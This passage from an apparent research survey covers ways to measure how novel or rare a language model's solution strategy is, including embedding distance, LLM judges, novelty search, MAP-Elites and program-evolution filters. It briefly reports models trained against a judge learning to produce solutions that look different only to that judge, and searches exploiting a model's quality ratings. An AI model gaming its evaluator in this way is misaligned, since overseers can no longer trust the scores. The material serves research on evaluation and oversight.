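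A metric for pairs is easy to adapt to a single solution. We would sample many solutions from the base model under the original task prompt, measure the found solution's distance from each, and combine the distances into a score. We would then score fresh solutions from the base model the same way to learn what counts as a high score. *GENIE* works similarly. It extracts answers to questions about a story's plot, setting and other features, then has a language model compare them with the answers from a reference population. In its tests, changing a plot moved the plot score by 0.71 standard deviations, while paraphrasing had almost no effect. The population came from 21 models instead of one base model, and the tests covered only creative writing.

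Word overlap can work the same way, with a fixed collection of texts as the reference. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, illustrate this with letters instead of words. If the collection contains "hello" and "world", then "lloyd" has one new letter out of five (y), two new pairs out of four (oy and yd) and two new triples out of three. They found that 93% of the ten-token sequences written by a 12-billion-parameter model were absent from its training data, compared with 98% in recent human writing. Long sequences are nearly always new, even in ordinary text, so the percentage for a model is hard to interpret without a comparison to human writing.

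How we combine the distances matters a lot. Suppose the base model uses method A 90% of the time and method B 10% of the time, and that solutions are 0.1 apart if they use the same method and 0.4 apart otherwise. A found solution that uses B has an average distance from the base model's solutions of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.37. One that uses a method the base model would propose one time in a million has an average distance of 0.40, which is nearly the same, although B is 100,000 times as likely as that method. The distance to the closest sample separates the two solutions better, at 0.1 and 0.4, provided that at least one sample uses B.

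Even a perfect metric could not show how rare a method is when it never appears in the samples. With no match in 1,000 samples, the 3/n upper bound on its probability is about 0.3%. Distance measures how different a strategy is from the sampled ones, not how unlikely it is, so a one-in-a-million strategy could be a small variation on a common one.

Real metrics also respond to differences that the search itself introduces. If another model edits the found solution, or the search favours long answers, the solution will be far from the base model's samples even if its strategy is common. In *GENIE*, one prompting method seemed to make stories more novel, but its stories averaged about 100 words, while those in the reference population averaged nearly 500. Having the base model rewrite the found solution would reduce differences in style but, as with likelihood, it could also make an unusual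 plan harder to detect with a measure that mainly responds to wording.

A safer use of embedding distance would be to pick samples for people to read. Nobody could read 100,000 samples from the base model, but someone could read the 50 closest to the found solution. If one of them uses the same strategy, the strategy is probably not much rarer than 1 in 100,000. Finding none would be much weaker evidence, since a solution with the same strategy but different wording could be among the other 99,950.

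## Language models as judges of strategy and novelty

After the samples closest to a found solution have been identified, someone must still decide whether any of them uses the same strategy. A person can do this for 50 samples, but not for the thousands that a study of trained models can produce, so researchers often use an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads several solutions and sorts them by strategy. On ordinary mathematics solutions, a good judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other. Judges are less reliable at deciding whether an idea is new to the world, and training a model to score well with a judge can make the judge's scores misleading.

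### How a judge groups solutions

Lee and colleagues give GPT-5.2 a numbered set of correct solutions to a problem and have it sort them into groups. For each group, the judge writes a short name, one or two sentences on the core idea, and the numbers of the solutions that belong there. With early versions of the prompt, the judge split solutions too finely, for example when one write-up used different notation or added a checking step. The final version lists differences to ignore, including variable names, the order of steps, the level of detail and verification steps. It also includes an instruction to merge groups when a distinction is unclear.

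The judge handles long lists in two passes. It sorts batches of up to eight solutions into groups, then sorts one representative from each group. Each solution ends up in the same final group as its representative. If the judge wrongly merges a rare solution with common ones in the first pass, the second pass can't separate them.

Hu and colleagues use a similar procedure, in which a judge model receives eight attempts at a problem at once and writes a prose explanation of which ones belong together. Another model then converts the explanation into a list of group numbers.

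These instructions suit mathematics better than plans. The two archive plans, one of which deletes the originals before checking the copy, differ only in the order of their steps and the position of a check. A judge that followed Lee and colleagues' list would ignore both differences and group the plans together. Plans would need another rule, such as treating two plans as different if they take an irreversible step at different points.

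### Agreement with people

Lee and colleagues tested their judge on the 80 human-labelled pairs of solutions on which word overlap and embedding distance had done badly. The judge matched the final label for 68 pairs (85%), while the human annotators agreed with each other on 64 (80%). On those 64 pairs, the judge made two mistakes.

The other ten mistakes were on the 16 pairs where the annotators disagreed and the researchers chose the label. The judge matched the researchers on only six of these, which is no better than guessing. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, also agreed with the human labels on 85% of pairs overall, but its percentages imply a different split of mistakes, with seven on the clear pairs and five on the disputed ones.

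Two mistakes in 64 is a good result, although the true error rate on clear pairs could be as high as 11%. The researchers developed the prompt on separate examples, so it wasn't tuned to these pairs. But the problems came from a set that GPT-5.2 helped select for having at least three distinct approaches, and the researchers kept a problem only if they could find two pairs of each kind. A random batch of solutions would probably contain more borderline cases.

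The number of strategies counted also depends on the judge. In 16 correct solutions from the 3-billion-parameter base model, GPT-5.2 found 2.30 strategies on average and Claude found 2.13. Both judges found fewer strategies in every model trained by reinforcement learning than in the base model. Among the trained models, however, the one trained with a bonus for varied equations had the most strategies according to GPT-5.2 and the fewest according to Claude. A large fall in the number of strategies therefore seems fairly trustworthy, but a small difference between two trained models doesn't.

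Indirect evidence also suggests that the judge's distinctions matter. Lee and colleagues gave small models written plans for solving each problem, after GPT-5.2 had checked that the plans were distinct. They compared sets of 16 answers that followed one plan with sets of 16 that followed four. The most common answer in each set from Llama-3.2-3B was right 45.0% of the time with one plan and 57.4% with four. We would expect a much smaller gain if the plans had differed only in wording, though a comparison with four rewordings of one plan would have made this clearer.

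Even a judge with a low error rate can make a new strategy look familiar when we check one found solution against many samples. Suppose we compare it with 100 samples from the base model, none of which shares its strategy, and the judge wrongly reports a match 3% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. A person can easily correct false matches by reading the three or so reported matches, but missed matches are harder to correct because finding them means reading the rest.

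### Matching solutions to a human list

Yang and colleagues give each of their judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, a problem, a list of strategies that people have used for it, four worked examples of the labelling, and one solution from a model. The judges are instead asked to match the solution to a listed strategy or label it as novel, and to assess whether its reasoning is valid.

The two AI coders gave the same strategy label to 85.4% of 924 solutions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.805. People settled the 184 cases where the coders disagreed on at least one label.

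The researchers also had people review 261 solutions on which the two AI coders had agreed about the strategy. The people's labels matched the coders' on only 84.7% of these, with a kappa of 0.793. If the coders' mistakes were unrelated, their agreed labels would be wrong well under 1% of the time, because they would rarely make the same mistake. Some of the 15% disagreement must come from human mistakes and different readings of the rule, but it is large enough to suggest that the AI coders also share some mistakes. A second AI coder therefore adds less assurance than an independent one would.

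Of the 217 strategies that people had posted, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 69%, GPT-5.4 60%, DeepSeek-V3.2 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 46%. The four together produced 175 and missed 42, including 15 of the 53 in geometry but only one of the 37 in algebra. They also produced 50 valid strategies that were not on the human list, 36 of them in combinatorics and probability.

The comparison favours people, because the list pools solutions from many contributors while each model answered once per problem. On a subset of 20 problems with 55 listed strategies in all, a second run raised DeepSeek's total from 28 to 36 and GPT-5.4's from 28 to 34.

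GPT-5.4 was also one of the coders, so it labelled its own solutions. This doesn't seem to have helped it much. In the final labels, it had 151 different valid strategies, and DeepSeek, which had no related model among the coders, had 152.

### Training against a judge

It seems natural to use a judge's strategy counts to reward a model for rare strategies. Hu and colleagues did this by giving correct solutions a larger share of the learning signal when few other solutions used the same strategy. They report that the trained model used a wider range of human strategies.

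They tested this with a version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20 AIME problems. For each problem, they grouped published human solutions by core idea to get a short list of methods. They sampled 32 answers from the model before and after training, and people checked which methods appeared among the correct ones. Both versions covered the same number of methods on 16 problems, and the trained version covered more on the other four. On one geometry problem it used all five known methods, up from two, and on a combinatorics problem it used three of four, up from one. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would be gains about one time in 16.

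Lee and colleagues got the opposite result. They trained Qwen2.5-3B using an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, as a judge to group the correct solutions. Each correct solution earned a bonus that depended on n, the number of correct solutions in its group. They tried bonuses of 1/√n, 1/n and a smoothed version of 1/√n. They then used both this judge and GPT-5.2, a *held-out judge* that played no part in training, to measure the average number of approaches in 16 correct solutions.

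| Training | Approaches, held-out judge | Approaches, training judge |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.30 | 2.03 |
| Correctness only | 1.79 | 1.70 |
| Correctness and 1/√n bonus | 1.43 | 1.66 |
| Correctness and smoothed bonus | 1.50 | 1.79 |
| Correctness and 1/n bonus | 1.49 | 1.71 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the number of approaches by 22% according to the held-out judge and by 16% according to the training judge. With the 1/√n bonus, the number fell by 38% according to the held-out judge and by 18% according to the training judge. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write solutions that looked different only to the training judge.

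Their other results suggest that this may not be the whole explanation. They also trained a model with a bonus for varied wording, which involved no judge. It used 34% fewer approaches than the base model according to GPT-5.2 and 18% fewer according to Claude Sonnet 5, which is almost the same gap. GPT-5.2 may merge solutions from such models more readily than other judges do. Claude's counts for the judge-trained models would help to separate the two explanations, but Lee and colleagues report its counts only for the other models.

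### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results.

| | Hu and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | 7–8 billion parameters, already instruction-tuned | 3 billion parameters, base model |
| Judge used in training | 32–72 billion parameters, same family as the model | 35 billion parameters, a later Qwen model |
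| Reward | Multiplies the learning signal by 1/f^α | Adds a bonus to correct solutions |
| Test of strategies | People, 20 problems | Held-out judge, 150 problems |
| Solutions examined | Every correct one in 32 tries | 16 correct ones per problem |
| Compared with | Untrained model | Untrained model and correctness-only training |

The differences between the tests could by themselves produce opposite results. Hu and colleagues count methods among the correct solutions from 32 tries, so a model that solves a problem more often has more chances to use each method. If a model uses a method in 20% of its correct solutions, the method has a 49% chance of appearing at least once in three correct solutions and a 93% chance in twelve. Training that raised accuracy without changing the mix of methods would therefore increase coverage. Lee and colleagues avoid this by always examining 16 correct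 solutions.

Hu and colleagues compare coverage only with the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding rare strategies and how much from reinforcement learning in general. Their method does solve more problems in many tries than ordinary reinforcement learning, but this isn't good evidence that it finds more strategies. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the held-out judge found fewer approaches in the judge-trained models' solutions than in those from correctness-only training. Yet the judge-trained models solved 64% to 66% of problems at least once in 32 tries, compared with 64% for correctness-only training.

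How much a judge's mistake affects training could depend on the form of the reward. Suppose all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and the judge wrongly separates one from the other seven because of its wording. Hu and colleagues measure each attempt's correctness against the group average, then multiply by a rarity weight. This gives zero for all eight attempts, so the mistake has no effect. Under the 1/n bonus, the separated solution earns 1 and the others earn 1/7 each. If the training then standardises rewards within the group, as GRPO normally does, the separated solution ends up about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the model would learn only from the judge's mistake.

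A drawback of multiplying is that it reduces the penalty for wrong attempts that use a common strategy but leaves the full penalty for those that use a rare one, because the judge groups wrong attempts as well as correct ones. A rare strategy that often fails early in training might disappear before the model learns to carry it out.

A larger judge may be harder to exploit, and Lee and colleagues point out that they trained only one size of model. However, the main text of Hu and colleagues' paper reports no check of the judge against human labels, so the judge's size is the only reason to think it was more accurate. A stronger comparison would have an independent judge count the strategies in equal numbers of correct solutions from their models and from versions trained only for correctness.

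### Whether an idea already exists

A judge can group solutions by comparing only the texts it is given, but to decide whether an idea is new relative to earlier human work, it also has to find that work.

Language models can judge novelty reasonably well when the comparison doesn't require a search. Tan and colleagues had people and a language model rank 30 solutions to MacGyver problems by novelty. The rank correlation was 0.80, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This estimate is rough because there were only 30 solutions, and the task is closer to recognising an unusual use of a rope than to knowing a research literature.

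Work on copied research ideas shows the gap between comparing and searching. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for earlier sources of 50 AI-written research proposals and papers. The experts found that 12 of the 50 (24%) either copied the method of one or two earlier papers or combined large parts of several without credit. The earlier papers' authors confirmed all 12. The figure rises to 36% if it includes cases where Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach those authors.

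In one example, the AI-written proposal used the term "resonance graph" where the earlier paper had "weighted adjacency matrix", but its method matched the paper's step by step. Expert reviewers in an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto had rated this proposal without noticing the source. Those reviewers were scoring novelty and feasibility, while Gupta and Pruthi told their experts to assume copying and look for it. A measure of wording would probably also miss the copying here, because the proposal described the paper's strategy in new words.

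Looking for copying may have made the experts too ready to find it. In four cases, the researchers who wrote the earlier papers lowered the experts' similarity score by two or more points on a five-point scale, and the confirmed figures take this into account. The study didn't apply the same search to proposals written by people, so it doesn't show that copying is more common in AI-written proposals.

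Gupta and Pruthi then tested automatic detection by having GPT-4o write disguised versions of 480 papers. When a model saw both the original paper and the disguised version, it detected the copying about 89% of the time:

| Detector | With the original paper | With a literature search | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 51.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 68.5% | 32.7% |

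Most of the difficulty was therefore in finding the original. Two other tools, the academic search system OpenScholar and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin, found none of the originals in a smaller test of 36 papers. Every proposal in these tests was a copy, so the percentages don't measure false alarms, and a detector that always reported copying would have scored 100%. The models are also old. Newer ones can search for longer, but more recent tests suggest that better searching doesn't solve the problem.

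### Novelty judges in 2026

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) supplies the related papers, so the model doesn't need to search for them. The benchmark has 1,381 research ideas, each with a human novelty score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel). Language models mostly gave scores of 3 or 4 and avoided calling an idea "not novel", usually finding some aspect to praise. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that six more recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, also tend to give scores near the middle of the scale. The models' written reasons resembled those of human experts even when their scores didn't, so a sensible explanation is not good evidence that the score is right.

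Judges may also favour ideas written by other models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared AI-written research questions with ones that papers had pursued. The judges consistently rated the AI-written questions as highly novel, and preferred them even more strongly in direct comparisons, but human experts disagreed. Many of the AI-written questions were narrow or stayed close to their source material, which the judges often missed unless the researchers asked about it explicitly.

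Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, tested how much an AI judge's verdict depends on how one asks for it. They took papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, whose originality reviewers had clearly praised or disputed. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 generate ideas in a single attempt from only the name of a research area, and assumed that these were less novel than the highly rated human ideas. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs of human and model ideas without knowing which was which. The professor preferred the human idea every time, including in 25 pairs where the strongest AI judge had not chosen it.

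Small changes to the prompt had large effects on the judge's verdicts. One version told the judge that reviewers had found one of two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel. For pairs containing an AI-written idea, GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the simpler question, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of pairs, counting changes to or from a tie. These changes are evidence of error even if the researchers' assumption about the AI-written ideas is wrong, since two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

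A prompt that worked for one judge could also fail for another. On human-written pairs, the same change in wording lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about 7. GPT-5.4 therefore looked like the steadier judge until the researchers added AI-written ideas. Changing the prompt reversed or otherwise altered between a quarter and a third of verdicts on average, even when the aim was only to compare two idea-generating systems.

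Searching the literature helped some judges, but not consistently. In one case, a judge without search correctly called an idea novel because it combined two concepts. After seeing one earlier paper on each concept, the judge dismissed the idea as a combination of existing parts. In another case, the judge correctly identified an idea as a mixture of known parts, then reversed its verdict because none of the papers it had been given contained the whole mixture. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with unlimited searches, still did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard search, and cost ten times as much.

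Some of this problem comes from the concept of novelty as much as from the judges. Almost any idea combines older ones, so someone has to decide when a combination counts as new. Judges asked whether an idea is "novel" have to choose which differences matter, whereas a strategy rule for mathematics at least specifies them.

Experts can disagree about novelty even after a result is public. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, with a layout resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system used in gene editing. A Copenhagen biologist said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026). The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that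 the team had shared its research with Claude. If the team had not published this work, even a perfect literature search would have missed it, and the finding could be new to the published record but already known to specialists.

### When the judge and the base model share a blind spot

An LLM judge has probably learned from much of the same text as the base model, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment the two come from the same family. If a rare strategy is unfamiliar to both models, the judge may mistake it for the nearest familiar one. The fluency of the writing may also affect the judgment, leading the judge to call an ordinary idea new or a strange plan routine.

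Nobody appears to have directly tested whether language-model judges miss unfamiliar strategies. Lee and colleagues built their human-labelled pairs from 32 solutions per problem from each of three base models. A strategy that those models use one time in a million would almost never appear in this sample, so the 85% agreement applies to strategies that models use fairly often. The instruction to merge unclear cases probably makes rare strategies easier to miss, since an unfamiliar strategy is more likely to seem unclear.

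The results from Yang and colleagues are mixed evidence on whether language models can recognize unfamiliar strategies. Their AI coders helped identify 50 valid strategies that were missing from the human list, so the coders didn't force every solution into a known category. But other language models wrote all the solutions that used these strategies, and two of those models came from the same families as the coders, so the strategies may already have been familiar to the coders. It is more worrying that people disagreed with labels the coders shared, although we don't know whether the disagreements were concentrated in unusual strategies.

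Some evidence suggests that judges don't simply favour their own model family. When Sternlicht and colleagues asked judges about one idea at a time, the three Claude judges performed about 8 points better, on a 100-point scale, when the less novel ideas came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 than when they came from people. The three GPT judges' scores changed by between −0.2 and +3.9 points. A tendency to call another Claude model's ideas novel would be expected to lower the Claude judges' scores. The judges could still share a blind spot with their family, because a judge can correctly rate its family's typical ideas as less novel and still fail to recognise something outside them.

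The evidence on presentation is also mixed. Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short plan stating its purpose and mechanism. When the ideas included some from Claude Sonnet 4.5, this lowered GPT-5.2's score by 6 points and GPT-5.4's by 8, but had no clear effect on the other four judges. With every idea in the same format, verdicts were no less sensitive to the prompt, and some prompt changes altered more than two thirds of them, so style can't be the main cause of the instability.

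A direct test of a judge that groups solutions would be to reword a solution several ways and check whether the judge puts all the versions in the same group. Lee and colleagues created such rewordings to test word overlap and embedding distance, but they don't report their judge's results on them.

Yang and colleagues' data could provide an easy test of the blind spot. The four models together missed 42 of the 217 human strategies. Researchers could have a model reword human solutions that use those 42, mix them with solutions that use common strategies, and ask a judge to group them by strategy without showing it the list of human strategies. They could do the same with the 175 strategies that the models did produce. Some of the 42 might turn up if the models had more tries, so they may not all be rare. But if the judge merged the 42 with common strategies much more often than it merged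 the other 175, its judgments that a strategy is familiar would be least reliable for strategies the models didn't produce, which are the ones we most want to detect.

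## Behaviour descriptors in novelty search and program evolution

A *behaviour descriptor* is a short list of numbers recorded when a solution runs, such as where a robot stopped or how much memory a program used. Recording these numbers does not require a judge to read the solution, and such a judge may mistake an unfamiliar strategy for a familiar one. Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by repeatedly altering them and selecting among the results, use descriptors to reward candidates for doing something different. They do this to produce new behaviour, but the same descriptors could be used to compare a found solution's behaviour with that of the base model's ordinary solutions.

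### Novelty search

Most searches reward progress towards a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argue that this can lead a search into a dead end. They compare it to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, which looks like the wrong direction. Their method, *novelty search*, ignores the goal and rewards only new behaviour:

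1. Run a candidate and record its descriptor. For a robot in a maze, this is usually the position where it stops.
2. Find the k nearest descriptors among the other current candidates and an archive of earlier ones.
3. Average the distances to these neighbours to get the candidate's novelty score.
4. Add the candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Make altered copies of candidates, favouring those with high scores, and repeat.

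Woolley and Stanley (2013), in *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, write the score as

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ),

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest neighbours of x in the space of behaviours.

Suppose k is 3, the threshold is 6, and the archive holds robots that stopped at (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 8). If we ignore the other current candidates, a robot that stops at (6, 4) scores 4.7, the mean of its distances to these points (7.2, 3 and 4), so it stays out of the archive. A robot that stops at (30, 40) is 50, 45 and 40 units away, so it scores 45 and enters. If three more robots then stop at the same place, one after another, they score 28, 13 and 0. The score measures novelty relative to what this search has already tried, not to a base model or human work.

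Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on a simulated robot that can sense nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. The search alters the small neural network that steers the robot. They compared novelty search with an ordinary search that rewards robots for stopping close to the goal, measured in a straight line, ignoring walls. Novelty search needed significantly fewer trial runs to produce a robot that reached the goal.

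*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) repeated the comparison with 100 runs of each method. On the harder of two mazes from the original study, novelty search succeeded in 93 runs. The goal-directed search quickly produced robots that stopped in a dead end about 40 units from the goal, and the search then made no more progress. On a "very hard" maze with extra dead ends, novelty search succeeded in 85 runs and the goal-directed search in none, although each run could test up to 250,000 robots.

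Their own method, *surprise search*, succeeded in 99 runs on both mazes. It extends the trend from the last two generations to predict where the next robots will stop, then rewards robots that stop somewhere else. So "new" can also mean different from what was predicted from the search's recent trend.

The maze experiments show that rewarding new behaviour can help a search when progress towards the goal is misleading. They don't test whether a high novelty score matches anyone's judgement of what is new.

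### MAP-Elites

Quality-diversity search keeps good solutions of many kinds instead of only the best one overall. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) illustrates with robot designs. The user chooses a score, such as speed, and a few dimensions, such as height and weight. Dividing height and weight into ten ranges each gives a grid of 100 cells.

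The search starts by placing some random designs in their cells. It then picks a design from the grid, alters it, tests the result and finds the cell for its height and weight. If the cell is empty, the search adds the new design. If the cell holds a slower design, the new one replaces it. This produces a map of the fastest design found for each combination of height and weight.

According to Mouret and Clune, some cells may never fill, either because no possible design belongs there or because the search failed to find one. An empty cell therefore does not prove that a behaviour is impossible, or even difficult.

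*Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019) explains that novelty search requires the user to define a distance between behaviours, while MAP-Elites requires the user to choose the dimensions of the behaviour space. One version of MAP-Elites moves the boundaries of its cells to fit the solutions found so far, and another divides the space into irregular regions so that it can handle more dimensions.

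### What a descriptor leaves out

If the descriptor is a robot's end position, a robot that takes the shortest route to a spot has the same descriptor as one that first tours the rest of the maze. Novelty search gives both the same score, and MAP-Elites keeps only the one that does better on the chosen quality measure. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* that solutions with identical descriptors can also differ substantially in how well they perform a task.

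Behaviour descriptors deliberately leave out detail. Woolley and Stanley explain that searching for new behaviour is often feasible because many different controllers produce the same behaviour. A more detailed descriptor loses some of this advantage because it distinguishes more behaviours. If we divide a maze into 20 × 20 squares, the robot's end position has 400 possible values. Adding its position halfway through the run raises the number to 160,000.

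Lehman and Stanley found that their maze result held when they added dimensions to the descriptor, so more detail doesn't necessarily ruin the search. But Woolley and Stanley warn that novelty search can get lost in very large, unrestricted spaces. They had a person watch the robots and select promising ones between short bursts of automatic search. This method solved the mazes three to four times as fast as novelty search alone. The person may have noticed useful features of the robots' paths that end position leaves out, or may simply have guided the search towards the goal.

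Descriptors also depend on the test conditions. If we run the two archive plans with a good copy and count the surviving records, their descriptors are identical, even though one plan deletes the originals before checking the copy. A second test with a corrupt copy would distinguish them, but someone would have to think of adding it.

### Descriptors learned from data and from people

For a robot in a maze, position is an obvious behaviour descriptor. When no descriptor is obvious, a program can learn one from data. AURORA, for example, compresses the recorded data into a few numbers that preserve as much of the variation as possible, but the features that vary most may not be the ones that matter.

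Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, instead learn the descriptor from judgements of similarity. Their method, QDHF, asks which of two solutions is more like a reference solution. If the answer is solution 2 and not solution 3, it adjusts the descriptor to reduce the penalty

max(0, m + D(1, 2) − D(1, 3)),

where D is the distance between descriptors and solution 1 is the reference. The penalty is zero once solution 2 is closer to the reference than solution 3 by at least the margin m. QDHF keeps collecting judgements and updating the descriptor as the search finds new solutions.

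They tested it on a robot arm, where the true descriptor is the position of the arm's tip, and on a maze, where it is the position of the robot. A program used those positions to answer the similarity questions, so the test shows how well the method recovers a known descriptor, not how useful people's answers are. The table gives the share of position cells that each search reached at any time, and the share that its final archive still covered.

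| Descriptor | Arm, reached | Arm, kept | Maze, reached | Maze, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURORA (best of four versions) | 63% | 20% | 47% | 24% |
| QDHF, learned once at the start | 63% | 34% | 38% | 24% |
| QDHF, updated during the search | 77% | 60% | 51% | 27% |
| True position | 80% | 80% | 53% | 53% |

QDHF reached almost as many positions as a search that used the true descriptor. But in the maze, its final archive kept only about half of the positions it had reached, probably because the learned grid put clearly different positions in the same cell and all but one were discarded. This matters little for exploration but more for judging whether a solution is unusual, because a rare behaviour that shares a cell with a common one will look common.

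The version learned once at the start, from random early solutions, did worse than the updated version, especially on the arm. This matters for novelty measures because someone measuring distance from a base model would naturally learn the descriptor from that model's samples, which contain few, if any, examples of the unusual behaviour the descriptor is supposed to detect.

Ding and colleagues also applied QDHF to image generation, where no true descriptor exists. The similarity judgements came from a model trained on people's answers. In a blind comparison with the best of a set of ordinary samples, people found the QDHF images more varied 67% of the time and the ordinary ones 25%. This is better evidence that the learned descriptor matches human perception, though visual differences between pictures may have little in common with differences in how plans work.

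### A language model chooses the cell

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) presents QDAIF, a version of MAP-Elites in which a language model writes the texts, rates their quality and places them in the grid. For example, to place an opinion piece on a scale from negative to positive, the method asks a model whether the piece is negative or positive and uses the log-probabilities of the two answers as the coordinate. The researchers found that equal steps in this coordinate didn't match equal changes in meaning, so they set the cell boundaries by hand, with narrower cells towards the ends.

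QDAIF filled the grid with better opinion pieces and short stories than ordinary sampling did. In a blind test, the human raters, who were co-authors and selected colleagues, agreed with the model on the category of 83% of QDAIF's texts. Two raters agreed with each other on 80%.

The researchers suspect that the search exploited the model's quality ratings, because these agreed less well with people's ratings at the very top of the scale. Placement in the grid could have a similar problem, because a search rewarded for filling empty cells will tend to keep any text that the model wrongly places in one.

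The choice of dimensions also affected what the stories contained. All of them were supposed to involve a spy and a politician. When the grid recorded which of the two was the hero, many stories focused on the hero and neglected how the characters interacted. If a user specifies genre as the only dimension, nothing in the search favours varying the narrator's point of view.

These descriptors come from reading a text rather than executing anything. They belong to strategy space at best and depend on the same kind of model judgement as grouping solutions by strategy.

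### Novelty filters in program search

Program search with a language model works much like evolution. The model alters earlier programs, and the system runs and scores the results. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) adds a filter meant to catch near-duplicates before they are run. It embeds the new code and compares the embedding with those of earlier programs in the same subpopulation. If the highest cosine similarity is above a threshold such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different.

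The language model can keep a program that looks like a duplicate but isn't, such as one where a single changed sign alters the result. But it can't reject a duplicate that looks new, because an algorithm rewritten so thoroughly that its similarity to the original falls to 0.90 passes the filter without the language model checking it.

Lange and colleagues tested the filter on one problem, fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii. Rejecting programs above the threshold gave substantially better results than no filter, and adding the language model helped only slightly. They conclude that embedding similarity is already an effective stand-in for novelty, but they measured the quality of the packings. A filter can save effort by removing some duplicates even if it often misjudges which programs are new.

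Another of their experiments suggests that the filter doesn't force a search to find new strategies. They started from an existing agent's solutions to ten programming contests and improved the average score by about 2.3%, but the changes mostly stayed close to the original algorithms.

In *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026) tested such filters more widely. They built 12 simple search systems that differed in how they chose earlier solutions and prompted the model, and ran them on five tasks, all scored so that higher is better. They then added five filters in turn: similarity thresholds of 0.95 and 0.8, each with and without a language-model judge, and a rule that removed only exact duplicates. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the solutions' embeddings.

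| Task | Diversity, no filter | Diversity, with filters | Score, no filter | Average scores, five filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs before a deadline | 0.02 | 0.06 | −91.9 | −95.9 to −91.7 |
| Moving data between clouds | 0.127 | 0.142 | 0.0098 | 0.0097 to 0.0098 |
| Shortest tour of 100 cities | 0.095 | 0.100 | −1,719 | −1,777 to −1,721 |
| Packing 26 circles | 0.26 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 2.04 to 2.34 |
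| Writing a prompt for school mathematics | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.51 to 0.53 |

Average diversity rose on four tasks, but the 95% confidence intervals are clearly separated only for job scheduling. The filters did not reliably improve scores. On circle packing, where Lange and colleagues had reported a large benefit, all five filters had lower average scores than no filter, although the intervals overlap. The two experiments used different search systems and models. Sakarvadia and colleagues also limited each search by tokens, while Lange and colleagues limited it by number of programs, so a filter that spends tokens on proposals it then rejects may look worse in the newer study.

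The filter's clearest effect was to lower scores on the city tour, where both similarity thresholds used without a judge did worse than no filter by more than the confidence intervals can explain. Small rearrangements often improve a good tour but may barely change its embedding, so the filter could have been rejecting the improvements.

The diversity figures also show why one threshold can't suit every task. Without a filter, the average similarity between two scheduling programs was 0.98, already above the 0.95 threshold, while the average between two prompts was only 0.60. The same threshold would reject many ordinary scheduling programs but hardly any prompts.

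These figures don't show whether the filters produced more varied behaviour, because Sakarvadia and colleagues measured diversity with embeddings, the same kind of measure most of the filters used to reject solutions. A descriptor for circle packing could instead record how many circles touch an edge and how much the circles vary in size. Two programs with very different code could then share a cell because they produce the same packing.

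A simpler change worked better than filtering. Sakarvadia and colleagues spent part of the budget on independent attempts from the same starting solution, then started the search from the best one. This raised the final scores of three established systems, including ShinkaEvolve, by 2% to 21%.

### Using a grid to measure distance from the base model

A grid could also measure how unusual a found solution's behaviour is for the base model. We would sample many solutions from the base model under the original task prompt, run them and the found solution, and calculate the fraction of samples that land in the found solution's cell. This fraction estimates the cell's *base-model mass*, which is a strategy probability that counts solutions in the same cell as the same strategy. MAP-Elites can't supply this estimate directly because it stores the best solution in each cell, not the number of samples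 that landed there.

If 20 of 10,000 base-model solutions share the found solution's cell, the estimated mass is 0.2%, or a surprisal of about 9 bits. If none do, the mass is below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. Rewriting the solution in more fluent language or tidier code doesn't change either result, as long as it still does the same thing.

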